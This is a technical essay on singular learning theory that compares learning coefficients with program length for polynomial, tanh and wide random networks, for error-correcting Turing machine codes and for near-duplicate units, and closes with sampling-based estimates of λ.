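A polynomial network with activation function z^p, with p at least 2, has fewer continuous symmetries than a linear one. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by t and dividing its outgoing weights by t^p leaves the function unchanged, but mixing different hidden units generally changes it. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large p, the set of functions such a network can compute has dimension equal to the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. The number subtracted equals the number of independent rescalings, since there is one for each hidden unit,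 as in a ReLU network.

They also prove that for large p, the derivative of the function with respect to the weights loses rank only at settings with an unnecessary unit. Such a unit has incoming weights that are all zero, outgoing weights that are all zero, or incoming weights proportional to those of another unit. At every other setting, any change of weights that isn't a rescaling changes the function to first order. The proof needs very high powers, and even with two layers of weights and at most four units in the hidden and output layers, p has to exceed 108.

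*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies a different kind of special point. The functions that a polynomial network can compute form a curved surface in the space of all polynomials of the same degree. This surface can cross itself or come to a sharp point, even at a function that needs every unit in the network. One might expect λ to drop at such a point, as it does when units become unused.

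Let δ be the nominal parameter count minus the dimension of the symmetry group. Graziani calls a setting of the weights good if small changes to it can alter the function in δ independent ways to first order. He proves that λ = δ/2 and m = 1 if every real setting within the allowed range that computes the function is good. This λ is the same as at an ordinary function. In one example, three families of settings compute the same function, symmetry relates the settings within each family, and all of them are good. Here δ = 8, so λ = 4, even though the surface of functions is singular at that function.

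The crossing does not change λ, because λ depends on how K behaves near each setting. Where the surface crosses itself, each sheet comes from its own group of settings. Near any one of these settings, the network computes functions on a single smooth sheet, so the crossing does not affect K there. In terms of programs, the function can be written as several unrelated programs, which multiplies its share by a constant factor.

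λ does drop if some setting inside the allowed range is not good. Suppose that small changes to the weights alter the function in only ρ independent ways to first order, where ρ is less than δ. Graziani proves that λ is then at most (δ + ρ)/4. Each of the ρ directions contributes ½. In each of the other δ − ρ directions, the function changes only to second order or higher, so K grows at most as the fourth power and the direction contributes at most ¼. The copied tanh unit with one input and one output added ¼ for the same reason. If δ = 8 and ρ = 7, λ is at most 3.75 instead of 4.

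The symmetry count also fails when a unit is unused. In Graziani's example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output computes w₂w₁^p x^p. It has two weights and one rescaling, so δ = 1, and λ is ½ for every non-zero target that weights inside the allowed range can reach. If the target is zero, K is a multiple of w₂²w₁^(2p) and λ is 1/(2p), which is 0.05 at p = 10. With a million data points, the unused unit then adds about one bit to the leading term of the free energy, compared with about ten bits for an unused linear unit before the log log correction.

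## The probability that a random wide network computes a narrow network's function

The bit counts so far are for real-valued weights, and most of them grow with the number of data points. If the weights have a fixed precision instead, there are only finitely many networks of a given shape. A random one computes a given function with some probability, and minus the logarithm of that probability is a number of bits that doesn't depend on the number of data points, as it is for programs. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) bounds this number by counting weights, much as one counts padded programs.

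In their setting, a narrow network called the teacher labels each input +1 or −1, according to the sign of its output. A wider network of the same depth, called the student, has weights drawn independently and uniformly from a set of Q values that includes zero. Let p be the probability that the student and the teacher give the same label to every input that can occur.

### The count for one hidden layer

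Suppose that both networks have d₀ inputs, one output and no biases, and that the teacher has d₁\* hidden units and the student d₁. Choose d₁\* of the student's units in advance. The student computes the teacher's function if these units have the teacher's weights and every other unit has an outgoing weight of zero. The copied units fix d₀d₁\* incoming weights and d₁\* outgoing ones. The d₁ − d₁\* spare units fix one weight each, and their incoming weights can take any value. The number of fixed weights is therefore d₀d₁\* + d₁. Each has the right value with probability 1/Q, so

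p ≥ Q^(−(d₀d₁\* + d₁)).

With ten inputs, three teacher units, 100 student units and Q = 4, each weight takes two bits. The teacher has 33 weights, or 66 bits, and the student has 1,100 weights, or 2,200 bits. Fixing 130 of the student's weights is enough to make it compute the teacher's function, so a random student does so with probability at least 2^(−260). The 97 spare units add two bits each, which accounts for the difference between 66 bits and 260. If the student were a padded program, the probability would be at least 2^(−66), however long the padding was.

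The number 130 appeared earlier as 2λ for tanh units with real-valued weights, at a setting where the spare units have zero outgoing weights and distinct incoming weights. Fixed precision only changes the number of bits per used parameter, from ½ log₂ n to log₂ Q.

### How close the bound is

The probability p can be higher than this because other settings also work. The three copied units can be placed anywhere among the 100, which gives 970,200 arrangements. If the teacher's units all differ and have non-zero outgoing weights, no two arrangements overlap, and the bound improves from 260 bits to about 240. Some students whose spare units contribute slightly to the output also give the right labels, because only the output's sign matters.

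Spare units can also cancel each other. With ten inputs this rarely happens, because there are about a million possible lists of incoming weights and two units out of 100 seldom share one. With a single input, cancellation makes a large difference. If 100 ReLU units have one input, weights drawn from −1, 0 and 1, and a target output of zero, setting every outgoing weight to zero takes 100 log₂ 3 bits, or about 158. But all the units with an incoming weight of 1 compute the same function, as do all those with an incoming weight of −1, so only the sum of the outgoing weights in each group has to be zero. By a normal approximation, both sums are zero with a probability of about 1/140. The units therefore need only about 7 bits, and doubling their number adds only one more. Unused tanh units with one input behaved similarly, since 100 of them could add as little as 5 to λ instead of 50.

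The figure of two bits per spare unit is therefore close to the true value when the units have many inputs, but far too high when they have very few.

### From a probability to a number of examples

In guess and check, a learner draws random students one after another and keeps the first that fits all n training examples. This amounts to choosing at random among all the parameter settings that fit.

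On average, one student in 1/p has the teacher's function, and such a student always fits. The learner therefore almost certainly stops within a few times 1/p draws. A candidate that mislabels more than a fraction r of inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − r)^n, which is below e^(−rn). The chance that some bad candidate among the first 1/p fits is then at most about e^(−rn)/p, and this is small once n is well above log(1/p)/r. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the learner's error rate is below r with probability at least 1 − δ if

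n ≥ [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / r,

with natural logarithms, p below ½ and δ below 1/5. The next table applies this to the example, with r = 10 per cent and δ = 5 per cent.

| Weights fixed | Number | Bits at Q = 4 | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own weights | 33 | 66 | 568 |
| The same, plus a zero for each spare unit | 130 | 260 | 1,913 |
| Every weight in the student | 1,100 | 2,200 | 15,360 |

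The guarantee for the student requires about 3.4 times as many examples as the one for a network of the teacher's width, but only an eighth as many as the student's nominal parameter count suggests. Like padding, the 970 free weights don't increase the number of examples required, so the increase of 1,345 comes from the 97 zeros.

If the number of examples increases to 5,000, the same argument shows that the share of fitting students with an error rate above 10 per cent is less than 10⁻²², except on extremely improbable training sets. More examples are needed if the teacher itself makes mistakes and the learner accepts a student with a similar training error. The bound for coming within ten percentage points of the teacher's error rate is then about 38,000 examples instead of 1,913, because it grows as 1/r² instead of 1/r.

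The guarantee depends on the free weights, just as the count for programs depends on padding. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a learner drawing uniformly from unpadded descriptions would be no more likely to draw a short one than a long one. Picking the single most probable setting that fits the data would not favour simple functions either, because all settings are equally probable.

### Deep networks and scale factors

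In a deeper network with biases, the construction copies the teacher's weights and biases and puts a zero on every connection from a spare unit to a used one. The weights into the spare units stay free. A spare unit can compute anything it likes, even from the outputs of used units, as long as no used unit receives the result. If layer l has d_l\* units in the teacher and d_l in the student, this fixes

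the sum over layers of d_l\*(d_(l−1) + 1)

parameters. Each spare unit needs one zero for every used unit in the next layer. If there are 50 of those and Q = 4, a spare unit costs 100 bits.

A scale factor makes this much cheaper. It is one extra parameter per hidden unit, which multiplies the weighted sum of the unit's inputs before the bias is added. Common training techniques such as batch normalisation already include factors of this kind. If the activation function is zero at zero, a spare unit is silent whenever its scale factor and its bias are both zero, and then its incoming and outgoing weights are all free. The number of fixed parameters becomes

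the sum over layers of d_l\*d_(l−1)\* + 2d_l.

The table compares the two counts for a network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of equal width and one output. The teacher's hidden layers have 50 units each.

| Student's width | Nominal parameters, ordinary | Fixed parameters, ordinary | Fixed parameters, with scale factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,701 | 5,701 | 5,852 |
| 100 | 21,401 | 10,751 | 6,152 |
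| 1,000 | 2,014,001 | 101,651 | 11,552 |
| 2,500 | 12,535,001 | 253,151 | 20,552 |

Buzaglo and colleagues describe the penalty for width as falling from quadratic to linear when units have scale factors. The quadratic term is the product of the teacher's and student's widths, so it grows as a square if both widths grow together. For a fixed teacher, both penalties are linear in the student's width, but scale factors reduce the number of parameters fixed by each spare unit in the first two hidden layers from 50 to two. A scale factor doesn't reduce the number in the last hidden layer, because with a single output an ordinary spare unit needs only one parameter set to zero.

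They also write that a student whose width is the square of the teacher's needs almost as few examples as the teacher would. The bottom row of the table is such a case, and its count is 3.5 times the teacher's, so the claim holds only up to a constant factor.

Scale factors have a similar effect on the learning coefficient λ. An unused tanh unit with N inputs, M outputs and no bias adds min(M, N)/2 to λ. With a scale factor, it adds ½, because one parameter near zero is enough to turn the unit off.

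A learner could avoid the penalty for width by choosing the narrowest network that fits the examples. It would then need only about as many examples as it takes to determine the teacher's bits. But that rule prefers narrow networks by design, whereas random weights favour them only because so many settings of a wide network's weights compute a narrow network's function.

### ImageNet

In convolutional networks, channels take the place of units, and a spare channel with a scale factor again counts as two parameters in the bound. Buzaglo and colleagues use this version to calculate how narrow a teacher must be for the bound to account for the error rates of real image classifiers. Their inputs are the size of ImageNet (about 1.28 million labelled photographs), δ = 5 per cent, the classifier's actual test error, and two bits per weight, a precision that lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage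 point. They solve for the teacher's width, assuming it is the same fraction of the student's width in every layer.

| Network | Test error | Teacher's width as a fraction of the student's | Teacher's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30% | 0.125 | about 241,000 |
| ResNet50 | 25% | 0.05 | about 159,000 |

At an error rate of 30 per cent, 1.28 million examples allow for about 277,000 fixed two-bit parameters in total. ResNet18's layers have between 64 and 512 channels, and its teacher's would have between 8 and 64. ResNet50's lower error rate reduces the total to about 231,000, and more of these are needed to silence its additional channels, so fewer are left for its teacher.

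Nobody has shown that a network with only 241,000 parameters can label every ImageNet image correctly. Networks that small can compute very complicated functions, but at the time no network of any size had labeled every image correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check whether the teacher exists. Narrow networks are much harder to train than wide ones, so failing to find a teacher would be weak evidence that none exists. The calculation shows how simple the labels would have to be for the bound to apply, but not whether they are that simple.

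### Continuous weights and margins

If the weights are real numbers, an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero, so the count must include approximate copies. Buzaglo and colleagues use the data to set the tolerance. They consider networks with one hidden layer, no biases and leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative sums by a constant instead of setting them to zero. Each hidden unit's incoming weights form a vector that points in a random direction, and so do the student's outgoing weights taken together.

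They assume that every training input lies at an angle of more than α from any boundary where a teacher unit's sum changes sign. They also assume that the teacher's output stays away from zero by a margin that depends on a larger angle β.

A student unit whose incoming weights point within α of a teacher unit's then has the same sign as that unit on every training input. In d₀ dimensions, a random direction comes this close with probability of roughly (sin α)^d₀. The outgoing weights must likewise point within an angle γ of the teacher's outgoing weights with zeros added for the spare units, where cos γ = cos β / cos α. The leading terms of the total cost, in natural units, are

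d₁\*d₀ log(1/sin α) + d₁ log(1/sin γ).

The two logarithms take the place of log Q. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1 radians, each incoming weight of the teacher adds 6.6 bits and each unit in the student adds 3.3 bits.

These terms don't grow with n if the margins stay the same as data accumulate, but a larger training set is more likely to contain an input close to a boundary. For Gaussian inputs and a random teacher, Buzaglo and colleagues can guarantee only a first margin that shrinks like 1/(n d₀ d₁\*). Each copied incoming weight then contributes about log n, twice the ½ log n of the free-energy formula. The margins they measured for Gaussian data were close to the limits of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for rounded weights.

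### Gradient descent

Guess and check is impractical for training networks. In the two-layer example it could take as many as 2^260 draws, and Buzaglo and colleagues note that experiments with it become impossible beyond a few dozen training examples. In small experiments of this kind, Chiang and colleagues found that random networks that fit the data generalised as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

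This agreement is suggestive, but the bound does not concern gradient descent. It shows that only a tiny share of the settings that fit the training data generalise badly, so a training method that generalises badly must strongly favour those settings. Some methods may do so, but Buzaglo and colleagues leave open which practical algorithms do.

They also ran an experiment in which redundancy alone wasn't enough to favour a sparse solution. In a diagonal linear network, each input's coefficient is a product of weights, one per layer. They sampled random weights that fit data in which only one input mattered. Networks with two or three layers were little better than one-layer networks at finding the sparse solution, and only deeper networks clearly favoured it.

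### Noisy labels and exact outputs

Label errors change the result because a network needs extra weights to fit them. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) study this for networks whose weights are 0 or 1 and whose units have scale factors. They show that if a fraction q of n labels is wrong, fitting the errors takes about nH(q) extra weights, where H(q) is the entropy, in bits, of whether a given label is wrong. For q = 0.1, this is about 0.47 extra weights per example.

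The number of fixed weights now grows in proportion to the data, so the error rate no longer falls to zero. If the label errors are independent of the inputs, it settles near 2q(1 − q). For q = 0.1 this is 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the teacher on the same noisy labels. The result holds for both random networks that fit the data and the smallest ones that do. Manoj and Srebro had earlier proved a similar result for the shortest program that fits, so random wide networks resemble short programs in this respect.

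Training on exact outputs gives a stronger guarantee than training on labels. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) considers networks with smooth activation functions and real-valued weights, trained on the teacher's noise-free outputs. Each training example imposes an equation on the weights. Every setting of the weights that computes the teacher's function satisfies this equation, but the set of wrong settings that still fit the data loses a dimension.

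With ten inputs, three teacher units and 100 student units again, but now with biases, the student has 1,201 parameters. Copying the teacher fixes 134 of them, by the same count as for an ordinary network with Q values, so the correct settings form a set of at least 1,067 dimensions. After 135 examples, the wrong settings that still fit form a set of at most 1,066 dimensions, so a random setting that fits computes the teacher's function with probability 1. Each spare unit adds one to the number of examples needed, and the free weights again add none.

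For deep linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues give a bound that doesn't depend on the student's width and equals the teacher's parameter count plus one. This independence is not very surprising, because d₀ + 1 examples in general position determine a linear function of d₀ inputs with a constant term, whatever network computes it, and the teacher has at least d₀ + 1 parameters.

### Copies and transformers

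The spare units can be active. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) fills a wide network with copies of a fixed teacher network and uses this construction to prove a bound that holds at every sufficiently large width.

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) applies the original count to transformers, starting from an actual program. The program is written in C-RASP, a small language for counting and comparing symbols, and earlier work shows how to translate such programs into transformer weights. A program with m variables becomes a teacher of width 2m + c, where c is a constant. For a student with L layers of width d, the number of fixed parameters grows as Ld, while the total number of parameters grows as Ld².

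Their example is a program with seven operations and nine variables that recognises balanced brackets, so the teacher's width is at least 18. For a seven-layer student, their formula requires fixing at least 645 parameters per unit of width, or about 332,000 at a width of 512. The penalty therefore grows linearly but steeply with width.

Extra layers also constrain the student's parameters. Skip connections carry the teacher's signal past a spare layer, but that layer must add nothing to the coordinates the teacher uses. At a width of 512, this requirement fixes at least 18,450 parameters per spare layer. These figures are upper bounds on the constraint actually needed, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues count only one way of placing the teacher inside the student. They report no experiments.

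## Partly used units

The count for random wide networks divides weights into those that must have an exact value and those that can take any value. Trained networks also contain units whose weights fit neither description. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) notes that Casper and colleagues found many units whose outputs were weak or correlated with those of other units, and could remove them without much effect on performance. For such units, the number of used parameters can depend on the amount of data and need not be a whole number.

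### A weak contribution

A linear unit with two inputs, two outputs and no bias has four weights and multiplies its input by a 2 × 2 matrix. In this example, the target is the matrix of another such unit, and its strength c is the product of the lengths of that unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the excess loss K is half the squared distance between the two matrices.

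If c is zero, the unit is unused, with λ = 1 and m = 2. For any nonzero c, the target has rank 1 and three independent parameters, so λ = 3/2 and m = 1. Kurumadani's counts for linear networks also depend only on the target's rank, so a strength of one millionth gives the same λ as a strength of one.

With limited data, however, the size of c matters. To keep K below ε, the unit's strength must be within about √ε of c, and the directions of its incoming and outgoing weights must each be right to within about √ε/c radians. The allowed angle is larger for a weaker unit because turning it changes the output less. If √ε is larger than c, every direction is acceptable, and the unit only has to be weak, as it would if the target were zero. If √ε is much smaller than c, all three conditions apply. The transition occurs when ε is about c², which corresponds to about 1/c² data points, or 100 for c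 = 0.1 and 10,000 for c = 0.01.

The volume of good settings gives the cost of the third parameter. If neither weight vector can be longer than 1, the settings with the right strength have a volume of order c√ε log(1/c). Requiring the right directions multiplies this by (√ε/c)². With ε = 1/n, minus the logarithm of the result is, up to a constant,

log n + ½ log(nc²) − log log(1/c).

The first term is the leading penalty for an unused unit. The second term is the extra penalty for using it, which starts from zero at n = 1/c². The table gives the second term in bits.

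| Data points n | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0 | unused | unused |
| 10⁴ | 3.3 | 0 | unused |
| 10⁶ | 6.6 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 10⁸ | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

Leaving the unit out adds nc²/2 nats to the total loss, which is half a nat at the crossover and 50 nats with a hundred times as much data. The number of this unit's four weights that are in use therefore depends on the sample size. The effective parameter count is 2 for small samples and 3 for large ones.

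A program that predicts the positions of the planets might include a small relativistic correction. It needs the whole correction if its output has to be exact, but a shorter program without the correction will do if a few decimal places are enough. Program length as defined so far covers only the exact case, just as λ describes only the limit of unlimited data.

The same competition can arise between whole solutions. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, point out that a slightly wrong program with a small λ can dominate a correct one until there is enough data. For example, if the wrong program's loss is 0.001 nats higher per data point and its λ is lower by 5, the leading terms favour it until 0.001n exceeds 5 log n, at about 54,500 data points.

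### Directions flatter than a square

Some parameters take fewer bits to specify than others, even with unlimited data. A parameter with K = w⁴ adds only ¼ to λ, as the copied tanh unit did. At a tolerance of one in a million, w can range up to 0.032 in either direction, compared with 0.001 if K were w², so stating its value takes about five bits instead of ten. One example is a network with a single weight w that serves as both the incoming and the outgoing weight of a linear unit. Its output is w²x, so K is proportional to w⁴ when the target is zero. The nominal parameter count is 1, the rank of the matrix of second derivatives is 0, and 2λ is ½.

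*Simple versus Short*, a 2024 post by Daniel Murfet, describes parameters of this kind in programs. In his example, a universal Turing machine reads another machine's code symbol by symbol and misreads each one with some probability. These probabilities are continuous parameters, which are all zero for an ordinary code. The machine may read the same symbol many times in one run, with an independent chance of error each time.

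Let w be the probability of misreading one symbol. If a single misreading can change the output, the output is wrong with a probability proportional to w. If the machine recovers from any single misreading, a wrong output takes at least two misreadings and has a probability proportional to w² or smaller. The excess loss behaves like the square of the probability of a wrong output, so it grows as w² for the uncorrected symbol and no faster than w⁴ for the corrected one.

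One way to correct errors is to run a program three times and take a majority vote. Suppose each run reads the symbol once, misreads it with probability w, and gives a wrong answer if it does. The vote is then wrong with probability 3w² − 2w³. When w = 0.01, voting reduces the error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. The square of the error probability stays below one in a million for w up to 0.001 without the vote and 0.018 with it.

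*Simple versus Short* proves that a symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) to λ if the machine can correct s misreadings of it. Murfet and Troiani later lowered this bound to 1/(2(s + 1)) by using the fact that the loss is a square.

| Misreadings corrected (s) | K grows no faster than | 2024 bound on λ | Later bound on λ | Leading penalty in bits at a million data points, later bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
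| 0 | w² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | w⁴ | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.0 |
| 2 | w⁶ | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3.3 |
| 3 | w⁸ | 1/5 | 1/8 | 2.5 |

The square appears because Murfet and Troiani chose to mix a small, fixed amount of random noise into every output. Without this noise, the loss would be proportional to the probability of a wrong output, and λ would be 1 for an uncorrected symbol and at most ½ for one with a single corrected error. Correcting one error halves the bound with or without the noise.

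### Two codes of the same length

Suppose two codes compute the same function and each has twenty binary symbols. In the first, misreading any one symbol changes the output for some input, so each error probability must be within about √ε of zero, and λ = 10. In the second, the machine recovers from any single misreading. Murfet and Troiani show that if a machine can correct any C errors among d possible kinds, λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)), which is 5 here. At a million data points, the second code's leading penalty is at least about 100 bits lower, although the codes have the same length. If the machine could correct any single error in a thirty-symbol code, that code would also have a lower λ than the first, since the bound would be 7.5.

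The correction routine also takes up symbols. If it adds k symbols that it cannot protect, the routine and the twenty protected symbols together have a λ of at most 5 + k/2, which is below 10 if k is less than 10. Repeated runs also take more time, but neither λ nor program length includes running time.

No machine can correct every possible error in this model. Murfet and Troiani explain that no later step can repair an error in writing the final state. Their bound therefore applies when only a chosen set of errors can occur, and does not by itself limit λ for the full code.

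The worked example is a small machine that accepts strings of As and Bs containing at least one A. Its code has six rules, one for each combination of three tape symbols and two states. Each rule specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move. Each rule has five possible errors, so there are thirty parameters in all. The machine runs for two steps on the six strings of length one or two.

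Of the 30 errors, 24 never change the answer on their own. For example, once the machine has found an A and entered the accepting state, writing the wrong symbol changes the answer only in combination with another error. If the machine writes a B by mistake and then misreads the rule for a B in the accepting state, it rejects the string, so the symbol is not padding. If only these 24 errors are possible, λ is at most 6 instead of 12.

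Each of the other six errors can change an answer on its own. Their probabilities cannot be negative, so their effects cannot cancel, and they add 3 to λ. For all thirty parameters, λ is therefore between 3 and 9, while half the nominal count is 15. The matrix of second derivatives has a rank of only four, because two combinations of errors have first-order effects that cancel. But moving from the correct code along either of these combinations would make some probability negative.

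It is an open question whether neural networks learn this kind of correction. *Simple versus Short* suggests looking at backup heads in transformers. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and a backup head takes over when another head stops working. Such heads exist, but this does not show that training favours them because of their lower λ.

### Near-duplicates

Adding an exact copy of a tanh unit with one input and one output increases λ by only ¼, while adding a near-copy increases it by 1 in the limit, because both units are then necessary.

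As with the weak unit, λ in this limit can differ from the effective value at realistic sample sizes. Suppose the target is the sum of two tanh units without biases, whose incoming weights differ by a small amount η. A single unit can match their combined output up to a term of order η², so replacing both with one unit produces an excess loss of order η⁴. Even when the tolerance is small enough to require two units, the outgoing weight can be split between them in different ways. If the separation is adjusted to compensate, changing the split changes the output only by order η³ and the loss by order η⁶. The effective parameter count therefore rises in two steps as the tolerance shrinks, first at order η⁴ and then at order η⁶.

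| Data points n, up to constants | What the data determine | λ | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/η⁴ | One unit's function | 5/4 | 2½ |
| Between 1/η⁴ and 1/η⁶ | Also the separation of the two units | 3/2 | 3 |
| Above 1/η⁶ | Also how they split the outgoing weight | 2 | 4 |

The constants can be enormous. For example, with incoming weights of 0.95 and 1.05, outgoing weights of 1, and inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the difference of 0.1 would put the first crossover at 10,000 data points, ignoring constants. But the best single unit has an excess loss of just under 10⁻⁹, so it takes about a billion data points to favour the second unit. The excess loss is this small because, over such a narrow range of inputs, adjusting the single unit's two weights also cancels most of the second-order term.

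The closest equivalent of near-duplicate units in a program is a pair of routines that differ in one constant. A short program would store one routine and the difference between the constants. If the constants differ by less than η, storing the difference to a fixed precision takes about log₂(1/η) fewer bits than storing the second constant from scratch. For near-duplicate units, when the number of data points n is above 1/η⁶, the penalty is 2 log n − 4 log(1/η), up to a constant, so η = 0.1 saves about 13 bits. Neither saving grows with n, and the second constant or unit still counts as used.

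### Finding a smaller network

Farrugia-Roberts defines the rank of a tanh network with one hidden layer as the smallest number of hidden units that can compute exactly the same function. For example, the network

2 tanh(x + 0.5) + 3 tanh(−x − 0.5) + 0.7 tanh(1) + tanh(2x)

has four hidden units, one of which has an incoming weight of zero. That unit is constant, so the output bias can replace it. The first two units combine into −tanh(x + 0.5), because tanh is an odd function. The rank is therefore 2, and the nominal parameter count falls from 13 to 7. If the coefficient 3 were 2, the first two units would cancel and the rank would be 1.

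An algorithm can find the rank by merging and deleting units in this way until none is redundant in Sussmann's sense. It sorts the units to find matches, so it takes time proportional to h log h for h units. By contrast, no algorithm can compute the program length of every function.

The rank doesn't detect near-duplicates, because it counts two units as separate however little they differ. Farrugia-Roberts therefore defines the proximate rank as the lowest rank of any network reachable by changing each parameter by at most ρ. On bounded inputs, changes of this size alter the output by order ρ, and so the loss by order ρ². Distinguishing the original network from the smaller one therefore requires about 1/ρ² data points, up to constants that depend on the network.

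Computing the proximate rank is much harder. Farrugia-Roberts gives a fast greedy method that adds each unit to an existing group if it is within ρ of the unit that started the group. This gives an upper bound on the proximate rank, which can depend on the order of the units. For example, suppose ρ = 0.05 and three units have the same bias, outgoing weights well above zero, and incoming weights of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10. Moving the first and third incoming weights to 1.05 merges all three units. The method finds this single group if it begins with the middle unit, but if it takes the units in the order listed, it groups the first two and starts a second group for the third.

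Finding the best grouping is like covering points in a plane with as few squares as possible. Each unit's incoming weight and bias are the coordinates of a point, and units can merge if one square of side 2ρ covers their points. Farrugia-Roberts proves that such a covering problem can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is therefore NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. A second proof relies on the difficulty of finding a group of units whose outgoing weights nearly cancel.

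This result is about the worst case, and the units of a trained network may fall into obvious groups. Even a poor upper bound on the proximate rank can show that a network is close to a smaller one. But a high proximate rank doesn't show that a network is hard to compress, because a smaller network with quite different weights might compute nearly the same function, or match the original only on the inputs that matter.

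### Units shared by several features

A unit can also contribute to several functions at once. When a layer represents more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition, some features have to share units. But features can share units even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

A linear network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs can copy each input to the corresponding output in different ways. One solution gives each input its own hidden unit. Another spreads every input over all four units, using weights of ½ and −½ arranged in mutually perpendicular rows. Deleting a unit from the first solution leaves one output at zero and the others correct. Deleting one from the second makes each output lose a quarter of its signal and pick up a quarter of each of the other three inputs, some with their signs reversed. If the inputs have variance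 1, the total squared error is 1 in both cases, but in the second it is divided equally among the four outputs.

Removing units one at a time can therefore overstate how many are dispensable. If a squared error of up to 0.3 is acceptable on each output, any one of the shared units can be removed, but removing two raises the error on every output to 0.5.

The learning coefficient λ is 8 for both solutions, as it is for any full-rank target at this width. An invertible mixing of the hidden units turns one solution into the other. In this network, λ does not depend on whether each unit has its own task.

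Some image files store a picture as a sum of wave patterns, and deleting the coefficient of one pattern slightly alters a whole region of the picture. Each coefficient adds to the file's length only once, no matter how many pixels it affects. A shared weight in a network is also counted once, but it may need a more precise value. If ten outputs depend equally on one weight, the loss rises ten times as steeply as it would for one output, so the range of acceptable values is narrower by a factor of √10. Specifying the weight to that precision takes an extra 1.7 bits at any sample size. Ten separate weights, at ½ log n bits each, would take about 100 bits at a million data points.

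In the small machine that looks for an A, one rule keeps it in the rejecting state when it reads a B. Misreading the new state in this rule can change the answer on three of the six inputs, but the error is a single parameter and adds ½ to λ. Murfet and Troiani also consider programs that sort their inputs into two classes and use separate rules for each. Every second derivative of the loss that combines one error from each set of rules is then zero. So the second derivatives contain information about which rules are used on the same inputs, but λ, a single number, does not.

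Non-linear networks generally don't allow units to mix freely, so shared and separate arrangements of the same function can have different values of λ. A reader's comment on *Simple versus Short* suggests that large networks run many short programs in superposition, and that these programs must constantly correct for interference from one another. If so, sharing would require error correction, and some of the shared weights could each add less than ½ to λ. The comment offers no calculation or experiment to support this.

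### Description length at a stated precision

One way to handle these cases is to replace program length with description length at a stated precision. This is the fewest bits needed to describe the function to within a tolerance ε, rather than exactly.

This accounts for the crossovers. A description needs to include the weak unit only once the tolerance falls below about c², and near-duplicates need separate descriptions only when the tolerance is small enough to distinguish them. It also explains why λ can be a fraction. Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 16, a parameter with K = w² needs two more bits and a parameter with K = w⁴ needs one more. The λ values of ½ and ¼ are therefore the number of bits added each time the tolerance halves, not fractions of a parameter. Urdshals and colleagues' theorem on codes for data makes this correspondence exact to leading order.

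However, the reply doesn't explain why λ is lower for more robust codes. The two Turing machine codes with twenty symbols compute the same function, so the shortest description of that function has the same length for both at any tolerance. But λ is 10 for one code and at most 5 for the other.

We could instead measure how many bits it takes to describe a code's parameters to sufficient precision. The robust code has a shorter description because its error probabilities don't need to be as close to zero. But this measure is the volume of good settings expressed in bits, so it necessarily agrees with λ. It can also rank codes in the opposite order from program length. At a million data points, the leading penalty is about 199 bits for the code with twenty uncorrected symbols and at most 150 bits for the longer code with thirty corrected ones.

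Most of those bits specify how reliably the machine reads each symbol. A learner that considered only exact codes would have no error probabilities to determine, and the corrected code would lose its advantage. Fixing the precision of a neural network's weights doesn't remove the advantage in the same way. If the possible values of a weight are 0.01 apart and the tolerance is one in a million, a weight with K = w² must be zero, while a weight with K = w⁴ can take any of seven values. A random network is therefore seven times as likely to have a suitable value for the second weight.

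The reward for robustness also depends on which errors can occur, and therefore on the machine that runs the code. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine with a routine that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running that part. The internal structure of the skipped part then has no effect on λ. Changing the universal machine changes program length by at most a constant, but Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable result for the geometry of noisy codes.

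## Do measured coefficients follow the counts?

Most values of λ so far come from formulas or hand calculations. Nobody can do either for a large trained network, so researchers estimate the local learning coefficient by sampling. They can then compare the estimates with known values, how well the network compresses, or a count of its dead units.

### Sampling near the trained weights

The sampler of Lau and colleagues starts at the trained weights w\* and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights down the slope of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them slightly back toward w\* and adds random noise. After enough steps, the visited settings follow a density proportional to

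exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²),

where n is the number of data points, β sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is

λ̂(w\*) = nβ × (average loss at the visited settings − loss at w\*).

This works because of the volume law, by which the volume of settings with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. The sampler weights these settings by exp(−nβε), and the resulting average of nβε is exactly λ.

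Logarithmic terms bias the estimate of λ even when sampling is perfect. For K = w₁²w₂² on the square from the first section, λ is ½. With a million data points and β = 1/log n, the value Watanabe's theory recommends, the expected estimate is 0.42. With nβ = 30, a common choice for large networks, it is 0.31.

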